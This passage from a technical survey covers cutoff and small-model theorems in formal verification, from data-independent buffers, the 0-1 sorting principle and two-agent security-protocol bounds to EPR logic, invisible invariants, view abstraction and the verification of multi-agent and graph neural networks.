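To see why this is enough, suppose the buffer copies messages without testing them and mishandles the messages A, B, C and D. It cannot invent a message, so it must lose one, duplicate one or deliver two in the wrong order. In each case some colouring exposes the fault:

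| Fault | Output | Colours of A, B, C, D | Coloured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is lost | A, C, D | white, red, white, blue | white, white, blue |
| B is duplicated | A, B, B, C, D | white, red, white, blue | white, red, red, white, blue |
| B and C change places | A, C, B, D | white, red, blue, white | white, blue, red, white |

The buffer takes the same steps on the coloured messages as on the originals, so the fault still occurs. Three values are enough because each fault involves at most two messages, and all the others can be white. The argument works for a buffer of any capacity.

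Debian's *ex_6.pml*, an example file for the model checker Spin, applies the test to a protocol that numbers its messages and resends them after a timeout. The file checks that if the sender ever transmits red, at some point the receiver has received red but not blue. This rules out losing red or delivering blue first, but not duplicates, because the program records only whether red has arrived, not how often.

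Other properties allow different mergers. In *Divide, Abstract, and Model-Check*, Stahl, Baukus and colleagues verified a similar wireless network protocol with 16 sequence numbers. They first replaced all possible inputs with the single sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, .... If the protocol delivers a wrong item at position k for some input, it can take the same steps on this sequence. The wrong item is a copy of the input item at some other position j, so on this sequence the protocol outputs j instead of k.

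This sequence still contains infinitely many values, but Stahl and colleagues split the requirement into four parts that can be checked with fewer. For example, the input 0, 1, 1, 1, ... is enough to check that the first item delivered is the first one sent. To check that every output has the right remainder when divided by 16, they repeated the numbers 0 to 15. The other two parts limit how far apart consecutive outputs can be, and together the four imply that every output is correct. From experience, they considered the full protocol far too complex for Spin to verify, but Spin could verify the parts once they had also simplified the channels and the processes irrelevant to each part.

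### Thresholds for communicating processes

Ranko Lazić extended the idea to CSP, a notation for processes that communicate through shared events. In CSP the specification is also a process. A *trace* of a process is a sequence of visible events it can perform, and an implementation satisfies the specification if all its traces are also traces of the specification. According to a University of Oxford summary, if both processes are data-independent, checking finitely many finite sets of values determines whether the implementation is correct for all sets.

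For traces, we can find a sufficient number of values by running the implementation and the specification side by side. Suppose the implementation never stores more than w values, the specification never stores more than v, and a single event or choice introduces at most l new ones. Then at most w + v + l different values matter at any moment. We can rewrite a failing run over a larger set to use only w + v + l values, by reusing those that neither process still stores, so w + v + l is a valid threshold. The threshold depends on how much data the two processes store, not on how many control states they have or how long they run.

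The count of v depends on the events so far determining what the specification has stored. Lazić's normality condition ensures this. Wang, Roscoe and Lazić explain the condition to mean that the specification has no hidden or unrecorded data variables. Without it, many sets of stored values could be consistent with the same trace, and the failing run would have to match none of them.

For a buffer with room for two messages, the implementation and the specification each store up to two values and each event introduces one, so the threshold is 5. For a buffer with room for 100 messages, the threshold is 201. Wolper's three colours are enough for both, because his argument also relies on the fact that the buffer never tests its messages.

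The counting argument fails for programs with arrays, because an array stores a value for every address and the number of addresses has no limit. Lazić and colleagues analyse a version of the program with infinitely many addresses and values. This version can simulate every finite one, so a property that holds on all its runs also holds for every finite memory. The reverse can fail, so their procedure, which always terminates, sometimes rejects a correct program. They used it to verify an interface that writes each word to three unreliable memories and reads back the majority value. The result covers memories of every size and words of every kind. Their programs cannot reset a whole array to one value in a single step, because results this strong do not hold for programs with that operation.

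### Process names as data

In many networks, processes store and send each other's names, so adding a process also adds a data value. Mazur and Lowe (2012) extended the method to such systems in *A Type Reduction Theory for Systems with Replicated Components*. A network with one process for each name is not data-independent as a whole, because its definition ranges over the entire set of names. Their theorem requires only that the network be fully symmetric in the names, though the specification must still be data-independent and meet a normality condition.

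The theorem uses a *collapsing function* φ. For a chosen number B, it leaves the names 0 to B − 1 unchanged and replaces every other name with B. If P ⊑ Q means that every trace of Q is also a trace of P, then for every set of names T with at least B + 1 members:

Spec({0, ..., B}) ⊑ φ(Impl(T))  ⇒  Spec(T) ⊑ Impl(T)

B must be at least a threshold that depends only on the specification. With few exceptions, the threshold is the largest number of places in any one event where the specification requires a name it has already stored. In the specification for mutual exclusion, some node i enters the critical section, then the same node i leaves it, and these two events repeat. Only the second event requires a stored name, and only in one place, so the threshold is 1. With B = 1, node 0 keeps its name and every other node gets the name 1.

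The proof needs symmetry because collapsing can hide a fault. Suppose node 7 enters the critical section and node 4 then leaves it. After collapsing, the trace is "1 enters, 1 leaves", which the specification allows. But since the network is symmetric, it also has a trace in which node 0 takes the place of node 4. That trace collapses to "1 enters, 0 leaves", which the specification forbids. In general, the proof takes a shortest failing trace and permutes the names so that those the specification must recognise in the last event are among 0 to B − 1. Collapsing leaves these names unchanged, so it does not hide the fault.

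The specification may compare names, but when two names differ, it must allow everything it would allow if they were equal. Collapsing can make different names equal but never the reverse, so without this condition the collapsed specification could allow something the original forbids. If a property also concerns which events a process can refuse, as in a deadlock, the threshold must account for the names the specification is ready to receive.

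The theorem reduces the number of names in the traces, but the network that produces them can still have any size, so B is not a cutoff on the number of processes. In the climbing template, for example, a specification that only forbids reaching level 4 stores no names, so its threshold is 0, but the fault needs five processes. Covering all network sizes requires a separate method.

Mazur and Lowe verify mutual exclusion using a finite model that records whether each of the four local states has no nodes, one node, or two or more. Checking this model against the specification with the model checker FDR proves mutual exclusion for every network of at least three nodes. The two smaller networks need separate checks. The model allows every behaviour of the real networks and possibly others, so a method of this kind can report a fault that no real network has.

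### The 0-1 principle for sorting networks

Sorting depends on the order of the data, so a sorting program cannot be data-independent. One kind of sorting algorithm, the *sorting network*, nevertheless has a cutoff of two values. A sorting network for n inputs is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps. Each step takes the numbers at two given positions and puts the smaller one first. Hinze and Martin point out in *Batcher's odd-even merging network revealed* that the network makes the same comparisons whatever the data.

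The *0-1 principle* states that a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones correctly sorts every sequence of numbers. The proof uses functions that preserve order, meaning that if a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b). They may give different numbers the same value. *Sorting networks* proves that every such function satisfies

f(min(a, b)) = min(f(a), f(b))

If f is a nondecreasing function, then min(f(a), f(b)) = f(min(a, b)), because both sides equal f(a) when a ≤ b and f(b) when b ≤ a. The same holds for the maximum, so applying f before a compare-and-swap step gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Repeating this argument for each step shows that if a comparison network turns a sequence x into y, it turns f(x) into f(y), where f is applied to each element.

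Now suppose a network fails to sort some sequence. Its output then contains a number p before a smaller number q. Let f replace every number up to q with 0 and every larger number with 1. Because f preserves order, the network outputs a 1 where p was and a 0 where q was when it is given the corresponding sequence of zeros and ones. It therefore fails to sort that sequence, which proves the principle.

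For example, a network for three inputs that compares positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, which is unsorted. If the dividing line is just above 1, then 2 and 3 become ones and 1 becomes zero, so the input is 1, 1, 0 and the output is 1, 0, 1, which is also unsorted. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again at the end fixes the network, and checking all eight sequences of three zeros and ones proves that it now sorts any three numbers.

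Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orderings but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of zeros and ones. Eleven of those sequences are already sorted, and a network leaves sorted sequences unchanged, so 1,013 tests are enough. The principle also applies to individual orderings. *A generalization of the 0-1 principle for sorting* (Rajasekaran and Sen, 2005) states that a network sorts a given ordering if, for every threshold, it sorts the sequence made by replacing values at or below the threshold with 0 and values above it with 1.

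The 0-1 principle limits the input values that must be checked, but it does not limit the number of inputs. Each additional input doubles the number of 0-1 sequences to check, and a proof for a network with ten inputs does not cover one with eleven.

The 0-1 principle can fail when the list of comparisons is not fixed. Consider a program that reads three numbers a, b and c, leaves them as they are if a > b and b > c, and otherwise sorts them correctly. Three numbers that are each zero or one cannot be strictly decreasing, so the program passes all eight tests, but it fails on 3, 2, 1. The proof does not apply because replacing the numbers with zeros and ones changes which branch the program takes. The principle also holds for some models of computation beyond sorting networks. *The Strongest Model of Computation Obeying 0-1 Principles* studies one based on minimum and maximum, and shows that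 certain versions of the principle hold for no stronger model.

### Two agents in security protocols

A security protocol should protect secrets however many agents use it. In *Security properties* (2003), Hubert Comon-Lundh and Véronique Cortier proved that, for a class of protocols and properties including secrecy and authentication, if there is an attack involving n agents, there is also one involving at most a fixed number b of agents. For secrecy, b is 2, with one honest agent and one dishonest agent.

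We can understand the secrecy result as merging names. Suppose Alice starts a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie uses Alice's messages to impersonate her to Bob and learns a secret that Bob meant only for Alice. If we rename Bob as Alice throughout, Charlie impersonates Alice to Alice herself and still learns a secret meant only for an honest agent. In the same way, we can merge all honest agents into one and all dishonest agents into another.

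The merger works only if an agent may run the protocol with itself, so it fails for a protocol that checks that the two names differ. The result limits the number of agents but not the number of sessions they run, so the two-agent check can still be infinite.

Two agents are not enough for properties that compare two situations. Vote privacy, for instance, requires that an observer cannot tell whether two honest voters have swapped their votes, so checking it takes at least two honest voters. Cortier, Dallon and Delaune (2016), in *Bounding the number of agents, for equivalence too*, proved that two honest and two dishonest agents are enough for such properties. Their theorem requires deterministic processes, standard cryptographic operations and no "else" branches, which tell a process what to do when a test fails. They also derived bounds for a wider range of operations and for protocols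 with simple "else" branches, and gave counterexamples, including one with complex "else" branches, showing that these more general conditions cannot simply be dropped.

### Special values and arithmetic

A small change to a program can make a data-independence cutoff invalid. For example, a program with two variables might read x and y, each an integer from 0 to n − 1, and drop y under some condition when it should forward both.

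| The program drops y if | Test used | Smallest n at which it can lose y |
|---|---|---|
| y ≠ x | Equality | 2 |
| y = 100 | One special value | 101 |
| y = x + 100 | Arithmetic | 101 |

A program with two variables that only tests values for equality has a cutoff of 2, and checking two values exposes the first fault. The other two programs pass with two values, and with any number up to 100, because renaming the values can change the run. For example, the program that looks for 100 stops dropping that value if we rename it 1.

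Special values are easy to accommodate if we know what they are. Lazic and Nowak (2000), in *A unifying approach to data-independence*, extend the definition to programs that can use constants and test whether a value has a given property. In this example, three values are enough if one of them is 100, since the two variables may need to hold two different values other than 100. If the program instead tested whether a value was even, two even and two odd values would be enough.

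Testing can reveal a value that the program treats specially only if the tests happen to include that value, so the assurance has to come from the code. Stahl and colleagues note that checking the program text can establish data independence, whereas the weights of a trained transformer offer no comparable way to tell whether it treats its symbols as interchangeable.

No algorithm can compute a sufficient number of values for every program that can add one, subtract one and test for zero, because such a program needs only two variables to be a two-counter machine. Arithmetic on names also violates the symmetry that Mazur and Lowe require. In their example, each node i in a ring sends messages only to node i + 1, and the last node sends only to node 0. With four nodes, node 1 can send to node 2 but not to node 3, so exchanging the names 2 and 3 changes what the network can do.

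## Small-model theorems for formulas, and tools that find the bound

Merging data values and deleting processes both turn a large failing run into a smaller one, and a similar deletion turns a large structure that satisfies a logical formula into a smaller one that still satisfies it. A *small-model theorem* states that if any structure satisfies a formula of a given kind, some structure below a computable size does too. A formula can describe one step of a system of any size, so such a theorem can help verify every size even when the system's class has no computable cutoff.

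### The Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey class

The best-known theorem of this kind is about the *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey class*. Formulas in this class begin with existential quantifiers ("there is"), followed by universal ones ("for every"). They may contain relations and constants (names for particular elements), but no function symbols. A *model* of a formula is a structure that makes it true. Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) explain in *Paxos Made EPR* that if a formula in this class has a model, it has one with at most as many elements as the formula has constants and existential quantifiers combined.

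For example, let T(a, b) mean that a trusts b, and let c be the chair of an organisation:

∃x ∃y ∀z. T(x, z) ∧ (T(y, z) → z = c)

The formula "someone trusts everyone, and someone trusts nobody except possibly the chair" has one constant, the chair, and two existential quantifiers. If it is true in an organisation of 1,000 people, then some person x trusts everyone and some person y trusts nobody except possibly the chair. Both facts remain true after removing everyone except x, y and the chair, so the formula also has a model with at most three people.

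The general proof is the same. Given any model of the formula, we choose elements for the existential variables that make the formula true, keep those elements and the constants, and delete the rest. The part of the formula after the quantifiers was true for every choice of the universal variables, so it was true for every choice among the remaining elements. It is still true after the deletion, because it refers only to the remaining elements and the relations between them haven't changed. If the formula has no constants or existential quantifiers, we keep any one element.

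The theorem is most useful for proving that a formula has no model. Consider the claim that someone trusts everyone and someone is trusted by nobody:

∃x ∃y ∀z. T(x, z) ∧ ¬T(z, y)

The bound is 2. There are two ways to define T on one person and 16 ways on two people. None of these 18 structures satisfies the formula, so no organisation of any size does.

Solvers can avoid listing structures by replacing each universal quantifier with one copy of the formula for every named element. The first example has three names and one universal variable, so three copies are enough. With k names and l universal variables, there are kˡ copies. The result has no quantifiers, which is why the class is also called *effectively propositional logic*, or EPR.

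### Functions and alternating quantifiers

The proof fails if the formula contains a function symbol. If f(z) is the manager of z, we may keep z and delete the manager, and then f(z) no longer refers to anything. Keeping the manager as well doesn't solve the problem, because the manager may have a manager too.

An existential quantifier after a universal one has the same effect. "For every x there is a y" means that some function gives a suitable y for each x, and *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes the standard way to replace the quantifier with such a function. A formula of this kind may have only infinite models. The axioms for a total order use only universal quantifiers, so adding them to a formula does not raise its bound. But if we also require every element to have a larger one, no finite structure satisfies the combined formula. The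 natural invariant for the Echo Machine, that every later output appeared in an earlier round, has this form too, which is how infinite counterexamples to it can arise.

Some functions still allow a finite bound. Suppose a formula has separate types for nodes and values, and a function gives the value for which each node voted. With two named nodes and one named value, we need to keep at most two nodes and three values. If we add a function that gives the node that proposed each value, we may have to keep the node that proposed a value, then the value for which that node voted, then the node that proposed that second value, and so on. Padon and colleagues draw an arrow from one type to another whenever a function or an alternation of quantifiers leads from the first to the second. If the arrows form no cycle, this process stops and the bound is finite.

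They used this condition to verify Paxos and five of its variants. They replaced round numbers with a totally ordered set, and sets of nodes with elements linked to nodes by a membership relation. To break the remaining cycles, the user adds a relation that stands for an existential statement, such as "node n has left round r" for "n has joined some round later than r". The system generates the code that keeps the new relation up to date and checks that the replacement is valid, but the user still has to supply the invariant.

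### Checking a single step at every size

Every step preserves a proposed invariant Inv exactly when the following formula has no model, where the prime refers to the state after the step:

Inv ∧ Step ∧ ¬Inv′

If the invariant is a claim about every process, its negation is that some process violates it. This introduces one existential quantifier, and the process that takes the step introduces another.

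*Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants* (Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck, 2001) illustrates this with a lock. Each process is idle, trying, critical or exiting. A trying process can enter the critical section only if the lock is free, and it then takes the lock. An exiting process frees the lock when it becomes idle again. If an invariant describes each process separately, a counterexample involves only the process that moves and the process that violates the invariant afterwards. We can delete all the others, so checking that steps preserve the invariant with two processes is enough for any number of processes.

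Some systems also have variables that store the name of a process, such as the client a server is handling. Each can name one process before the step and another after it, so b such variables raise the bound to 2b + 2. If a step can only set such a variable to a process that is already named, b + 2 is enough. An invariant about pairs of processes adds one to either bound, because a violation then involves two processes. None of these bounds depends on the number of local states.

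In the climbing template, a step involves the process that climbs and a companion on the same level, so the bound is 3 for an invariant about single processes. Reaching the fault from the initial state takes five processes, but the check considers every state that satisfies the proposed invariant, whether or not the system can reach it. For example, two processes on level 3 satisfy the invariant "no process is on level 4", and one of them can then climb to level 4, so the check rejects this invariant with only two processes.

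The bound is therefore not a cutoff for the system. Padon and colleagues note that their modelling language can express any computation even when its formulas stay within EPR, so no algorithm can decide safety for all such systems. An algorithm can always check whether a given invariant of the right form is inductive, but it cannot always find one.

Bounds for single steps can also differ from cutoffs for whole runs of the same system. Xu (2005), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Systems*, points out that a token ring may have different bounds under this method and under Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem. The small-model theorem does not directly cover liveness proofs, which usually need a *ranking*, a measure of progress that cannot decrease forever. Fang, Piterman and colleagues developed separate proof rules for liveness in *Liveness with Invisible Ranking*.

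### Invisible invariants

Pnueli and colleagues also automated the search for an invariant. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute all reachable states of an instance at the bound.
2. Keep only the information about process 1 and the shared variables.
3. Replace process 1 with an arbitrary process, which gives a claim about every process.
4. Check, at the bound, that the claim is an inductive invariant and implies the property.

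The user never needs to see the invariant, so Pnueli and colleagues call it "invisible". The generalisation in step 3 is a guess, but a wrong guess cannot lead to a false proof because step 4 checks it.

The method's first attempt fails for the lock. With two processes, it finds that if the lock is free, process 1 is idle or trying, and it generalizes this to every process. The resulting invariant holds in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive. It allows a state in which the lock is taken, one process is exiting and another is critical. When the exiting process frees the lock, the other is still critical, which violates the invariant.

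The second attempt uses three processes and keeps the information about two of them. It produces the same invariant as for Namjoshi's shared-flag protocol: while a process is critical or exiting, the lock is taken and no other process is in either stage. The invariant excludes the bad state, implies mutual exclusion, and is inductive with three processes, so by the theorem it proves mutual exclusion for any number of processes.

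Pnueli and colleagues then applied the method to a cache protocol by Steven German. In this protocol, clients ask a central controller for shared or exclusive access to a piece of data, and no client may have exclusive access while another has any access. The protocol uses both disjunctive and conjunctive guards, so Emerson and Kahlon's cutoffs do not cover it.

| Version of the protocol | Invariant describes | Result | Time to find and check the invariant |
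|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single processes | Not inductive | – |
| With a variable that records the last client granted access | Single processes | Correct at every size | 1.97 + 31.43 seconds |
| Original | Pairs of processes | Correct at every size | 15.42 + 186.82 seconds |

The successful check with the extra variable used four clients. On two faulty versions of the protocol, the method found inductive invariants about pairs, but these invariants did not imply the property, so the method correctly gave no proof.

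### Guessing with a language model

Many protocol descriptions use sets, functions and alternating quantifiers freely, so the small-model theorem gives no bound for them. A tool can still look for an invariant on small instances, but proving it for all sizes requires another method.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents IC3Syn, a tool that uses a language model to propose parts of the invariant. IC3Syn repeatedly looks for a state that the current conditions allow but from which one step can violate the property. It traces this state back until it finds one with no predecessor among the states still allowed at that stage. It then prompts the language model for conditions that exclude that earlier state. A model checker rejects any condition that fails in a reachable state of the small instance,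 and IC3Syn uses further checks to choose which of the others to add.

Breaking up the task this way helped greatly with two-phase commit, a protocol in which nodes vote on whether to commit or abort a transaction. When Cao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure, it made 44 attempts before time ran out. Many of its conditions were correct, but others were too strong. One required that an abort signal go out only if some node had not voted yes, but a node can also cause an abort by voting yes and then crashing. The counterexamples did not show which condition was at fault. IC3Syn completed the same task in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model, and its final invariant added eight conditions to the safety property.

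If the language model finds no useful condition, IC3Syn can exclude the known bad states one by one. The search on a finite instance therefore always ends, but a list of particular states may be of little use at larger sizes. Cao and colleagues used a separate proof system, TLAPS, to prove that the invariants hold at every size. They succeeded for all 29 protocols they tried, including one for changing the members of a MongoDB database group. None of the four earlier tools they compared, including SWISS (Hance and colleagues, 2021), has a reported solution for that protocol.

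Without such a proof, checking an invariant at one size establishes it only for that size. *ChonkyBFT* (2025) describes the consensus protocol of the blockchain system ZKsync and an inductive invariant of 18 lemmas. A model checker verified the invariant for runs of any length, but only with six replicas, at most one of them faulty. The case for other sizes rests on the small-scope hypothesis. Pnueli and colleagues' check with four clients, by contrast, covers every size because the small-model theorem supplies the bound.

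### Detecting a cutoff during the search

Other tools start with small instances and increase the size until they can prove that larger instances add no new behavior. *Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs* (Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl, 2010) studies programs in which any number of identical threads communicate through shared variables. A *thread state* consists of the values of the shared variables and the local state of one thread. There are finitely many thread states, and adding threads can only make more of them reachable, so beyond some size no new ones become reachable. The smallest such size is a cutoff for every property that forbids a particular thread state.

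It is hard to know when this has happened, because the set of reachable states can stay the same for several sizes and then grow again. In Jaber and colleagues' broadcast example with cycles of three and five states, a few broadcasts are enough to visit every position on both cycles, but reaching the error state requires 16 processes.

To rule out later growth, note that the first new thread state must come from a single step taken when all the thread states present are already known. This leaves a finite list of candidates, and a backward search like the one for broadcast protocols can determine whether any size can reach them. If none can, the current size is a cutoff. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík note in *All for the Price of Few* (2013) that Kaiser and colleagues' method always finds an answer for its class of systems, which corresponds essentially to Petri nets. The size can still be large.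 For a model of a Kanban production system, the method has to compute the reachable states of instances up to at least size 20.

Abdulla and colleagues' own method, *view abstraction*, also applies to systems whose verification is undecidable. A *view* is what remains of a global state after deleting all but at most k processes. For each k, the tool runs two searches:

- The first explores the instances of size up to k exactly. If it finds a fault, the system is faulty.
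- The second collects views. It starts with the views of the initial states, assembles larger states from the views it has, applies every possible step, and adds the views of the results. It stops when no new views appear.

The collected views include every view of every reachable state, at all sizes. If no combination of them forms a faulty state, the system is correct at every size. Otherwise the tool increases k by one, because the fault may be real or may come from combining views that never occur together.

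For systems with guards, a small-model lemma shows that the second search only has to assemble states of k + 1 processes, rather than states of unlimited size. A step changes one process, so its effect on a view of k processes depends on those k and at most one more, whose state may enable the step. If several processes have to act together, the number needed is correspondingly larger.

Burns' mutual exclusion protocol illustrates when the tool stops. The processes are arranged in a row, and each has six local states. A process in states 4 to 6 has its flag up, and state 6 is the critical section. A process can move from state 4 to 5 only if every flag to its left is down, and from 5 to 6 only if every flag to its right is down. With k = 1, the tool finds that a process can be in any of the six states, which does not rule out two processes being in state 6 at the same time.

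With k = 2, the search finds every ordered pair of states except 6,5 and 6,6. We can see why these two never occur:

- The pair 6,5 could come from 6,4 if the right-hand process moved, but the flag to its left is up.
- It could also come from 5,5 if the left-hand process moved, but the flag to its right is up.
- The pair 6,6 could come from 5,6, but the same guard prevents that step.
- It could otherwise come only from 6,5, which never occurs.

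Extra processes cannot make these guards easier to satisfy, so the argument holds for every size.

Abdulla and colleagues tested the tool on 15 systems, and it stopped at k = 1 or k = 2 for 12 of them. For systems arranged as trees, k is the depth of the view. A model of a critical section needed k = 5. German's cache protocol needed k = 6 and took 15.3 seconds, but the tool did not use the extra variable that Pnueli and colleagues had added for their faster proof. The tool failed on the Kanban system.

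On the climbing template, the second search would be inconclusive for k from 1 to 4, because the views it collects always include a process on level 4. The first search would then find the fault at k = 5.

Abdulla and colleagues prove that view abstraction always succeeds on a correct system if adding processes never prevents a step and an algorithm can carry out each part of the search. Such a system has finitely many minimal combinations of local states that never occur together with any number of processes, and the size of the largest is a sufficient k. Guards that restrict all other processes, as in Burns' protocol, violate the first condition, so the tool was not guaranteed to stop on that protocol, although it did.

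### A cutoff theorem for model transformations

In *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations*, Levi Lúcio (2026) proves a cutoff theorem for programs that convert one kind of structured document into another, such as a UML diagram of a software design into the outline of a Java program. The cutoff is on the number of elements in the input. The programs are written in DSLTrans, a language designed to be too weak to express every computation. Its rules find small patterns in the input and add elements to the output.

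The theorem covers properties such as "every UML package produces a Java package declaration". If this property fails for some package in a large diagram, we can delete everything except that package and the elements the diagram format requires it to have. Every rule that applies to the smaller diagram also applied to the larger one, so the smaller output contains nothing new, and the declaration is still missing.

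This argument depends on several restrictions:

- Rules cannot require an element to be absent, because deleting that element could let a rule apply and create the missing output.
- Rules cannot delete or change output, because a smaller input could then leave in place something that the larger one removed.
- Patterns cannot follow chains of unlimited length, because deletion could break a chain that a match needs.
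- Properties can require that something exists, but not that it is absent or unique. If a large diagram wrongly produces two declarations, a smaller one may produce only one.

Attributes such as names and numbers must also have finitely many possible values. For ordinary programs, the tool groups the values automatically, and a proof using the groups applies to the original program only if the grouping preserves the distinctions the property depends on.

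Lúcio gives three formulas for the cutoff and uses the smallest result. One of them is

K = p(1 + (m − 1)rd)(a + 1)

where p is the size of the larger pattern in the property, m is the largest number of input elements that a relevant rule matches, r is the number of relevant rules, d is the length of the longest chain of rules that depend on one another, and a is the number of further elements that one element can require. For the property that every UML attribute produces a Java field, Lúcio's worked example has p = 1, m = 3, r = 8, d = 1 and a = 5, so K = 17 × 6 = 102. The main text gives 78 for the same property.

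Such bounds are often too large for a solver, so the tool calculates a separate bound for each type of element and leaves out irrelevant rules. For one property of methods that add items to a list, this reduced the bound from 735 to 6, and the proof took about six minutes.

Lúcio tested the tool on 899 properties of 29 transformations, with a limit of ten minutes per property. It proved 552, found counterexamples to 345, and left two undecided. Many of the 345 were deliberately false, including 200 in two stress tests. Earlier methods for DSLTrans, which listed every possible combination of rules, often ran out of memory or took hours on transformations with 15 to 20 rules. The new tool handled a realistic transformation with 55 rules and a stress test with 200 rules.

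Lúcio also varied the limits for 12 of the properties, ten of which were false. For each false property, the tool found the counterexample at the calculated limits but missed it when every limit was one lower, which would have produced a false proof.

A reported counterexample can still be wrong. In a check of a transformation from business processes to Petri nets, the tool rejected a property that used a general element type, because this let several rules apply to one element at once. Lúcio then rewrote the property for two specific pairs of types, and the tool proved both versions in 3.4 seconds each. The original check took 384 seconds.

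## Symmetry, locality and interchangeable symbols in trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a fixed structure, its *architecture*, and a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

Engineers choose a network's architecture, so they can prove facts about it that hold for any weights. If a cutoff proof needs a property that depends on the weights, training has to produce that property, and someone then has to check that the trained network has it.

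### Many agents that run the same network

When every agent in a system runs a copy of the same network, the network is part of the template, so the token-ring cutoffs apply to these agents under the same conditions as before. Research on multi-agent systems has produced cutoffs for other kinds of interaction.

*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) considers systems whose number of agents is unknown at design time. Verifying them is undecidable in general, but the paper gives cutoff procedures for three classes, which differ in how the agents interact with each other and with their environment. For one class of systems, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proves that the cutoff is the number of agents the property mentions. The properties can describe what agents know as well as what they do, but cannot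 use the next-step operator. Most properties in this field mention one or two agents, so checking a system of that size is usually enough.

The agents in that work were ordinary programs. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. The network turns an agent's state and the environment's state into a percept, and an ordinary program uses the percept to determine the available actions. All agents act at the same time, and each then updates its state using its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that occurred. An agent can therefore detect that some agent performed an action, but not which agents did or how many.

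This restriction makes a copying argument possible. If we add an agent that does exactly what an existing agent does, the set of actions stays the same, so no other agent behaves differently. A larger system can therefore reproduce every run of a smaller one.

For a property of m agents, Kouvaros and colleagues keep those m agents and replace all the others with one abstract agent. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of the others occupies. The resulting abstract system can match every run of every instance with more than m agents. In the other direction, for any number of steps b, some large enough instance can match the abstract system for b steps. This gives two procedures:

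- If the property must hold on every run, it is enough to check the abstract system and the instance with exactly m agents.
- If the property requires only that a suitable run exists, it is enough to check the instances from size m up to the first one that can match the abstract system for the required number of steps.

They tested the method on a game about guarding a colony. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. In each step an agent either guards, which costs 2 points, or rests. A resting agent gains 1 point if somebody is guarding and loses 3 if nobody is. An agent with no points left dies. A small network, with two hidden layers of four neurons each, reads an agent's health and determines whether the agent volunteers. Volunteers may guard or rest, and the other agents can only rest. The network learned the game with four agents that all used the same weights.

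One property was that, for any two agents, the colony can act so that both are alive after k steps. For k = 2, this holds at every colony size. For k from 3 to 5, it fails with two agents and holds with three or more, because three agents who take turns guarding each lose 2 points and gain 2 every three steps, while two agents who take turns each lose 1 point overall every two steps. The proof for all sizes needed only the instances with two and three agents. Checking six agents directly for four steps took more than an hour, at which point the experiment stopped.

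The stronger requirement, that two or three given agents survive on every run, fails after a single step, because all the volunteers may rest at the same time, and then every agent loses all 3 of its points.

The agents here are exactly symmetric by design. All copies share their weights, and the communication rules hide the number of agents. Training affects only the outcome of the finite checks. If the agents were trained further separately, they would no longer run the same template. If they could count each other's messages, the copying argument would fail even with shared weights.

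The finite checks are harder for neural agents than for ordinary templates. Kouvaros and colleagues consider only properties over a fixed number of steps, because verification without such a limit is undecidable even for a known number of neural agents. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) reports the same obstacle for agents whose networks have memory. Its procedures can settle some questions about unlimited time by examining finite runs, but none can settle every case.

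### Graph networks and bounded neighbourhoods

A *graph neural network* processes data about connected objects, such as accounts in a social network or atoms in a molecule. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of a network that labels accounts as humans or bots. One requirement might be that it labels every account sending at least 100 messages a minute as a bot.

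Each node of the graph starts with a list of numbers that describes it. The network then works in rounds, one for each layer. In round i, every node updates its list by the same rule:

new list = Nᵢ(old list, sum of the neighbours' old lists)

Here Nᵢ is a small neural network that all nodes share. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renaming the nodes does not change the result. (On real hardware, rounding can make a sum depend slightly on the order, unless the program fixes one.)

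The update rule also makes the network *local*. After one round, a node's list depends only on itself and its neighbours. After L rounds, it depends only on nodes at most L connections away. If each node has at most d neighbours, the number of these nodes is at most

1 + d + d(d − 1) + ... + d(d − 1)ᴸ⁻¹

For d = 3 and L = 2, this is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For d = 10 and L = 3, it is 911.

The result is a cutoff. Suppose a two-round network misclassifies some node in a graph of a million nodes, each with at most three neighbours. We can delete every node more than two connections away from the misclassified one. The misclassified node's output stays the same and every remaining node still has at most three neighbours, so the network makes the same mistake in a graph of at most 10 nodes. Whatever the network's weights, checking all graphs of up to 10 nodes is therefore enough for any property that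 concerns one node's output and the initial data within two connections of it.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, use a version of this argument to show that an algorithm can verify such properties. They replace the neighbourhood with a tree of depth L that produces the same output at its root. There are finitely many tree shapes, but the numbers on the nodes can take infinitely many values, so no finite list of tests can cover them all. For each shape, the algorithm unfolds the computation into an ordinary neural network and uses a known procedure to decide whether any input numbers lead to a forbidden output.

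The check can require a great deal of computation. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that deciding whether a network accepts some node of some graph is NEXP-complete when the number of neighbours per node is limited, even if the limit is three. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The idea for the proof came from the language model GPT-6 Astra.

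The proof stores a Turing machine's tape as a single number. In a simplified version, 0.312 stands for a tape with the symbols 3, 1 and 2. Adding a 4 at the front gives (0.312 + 4)/10 = 0.4312, and removing it gives 10 × 0.4312 − 4 = 0.312. A network can do this arithmetic, so it can check a step of the machine by comparing the numbers before and after.

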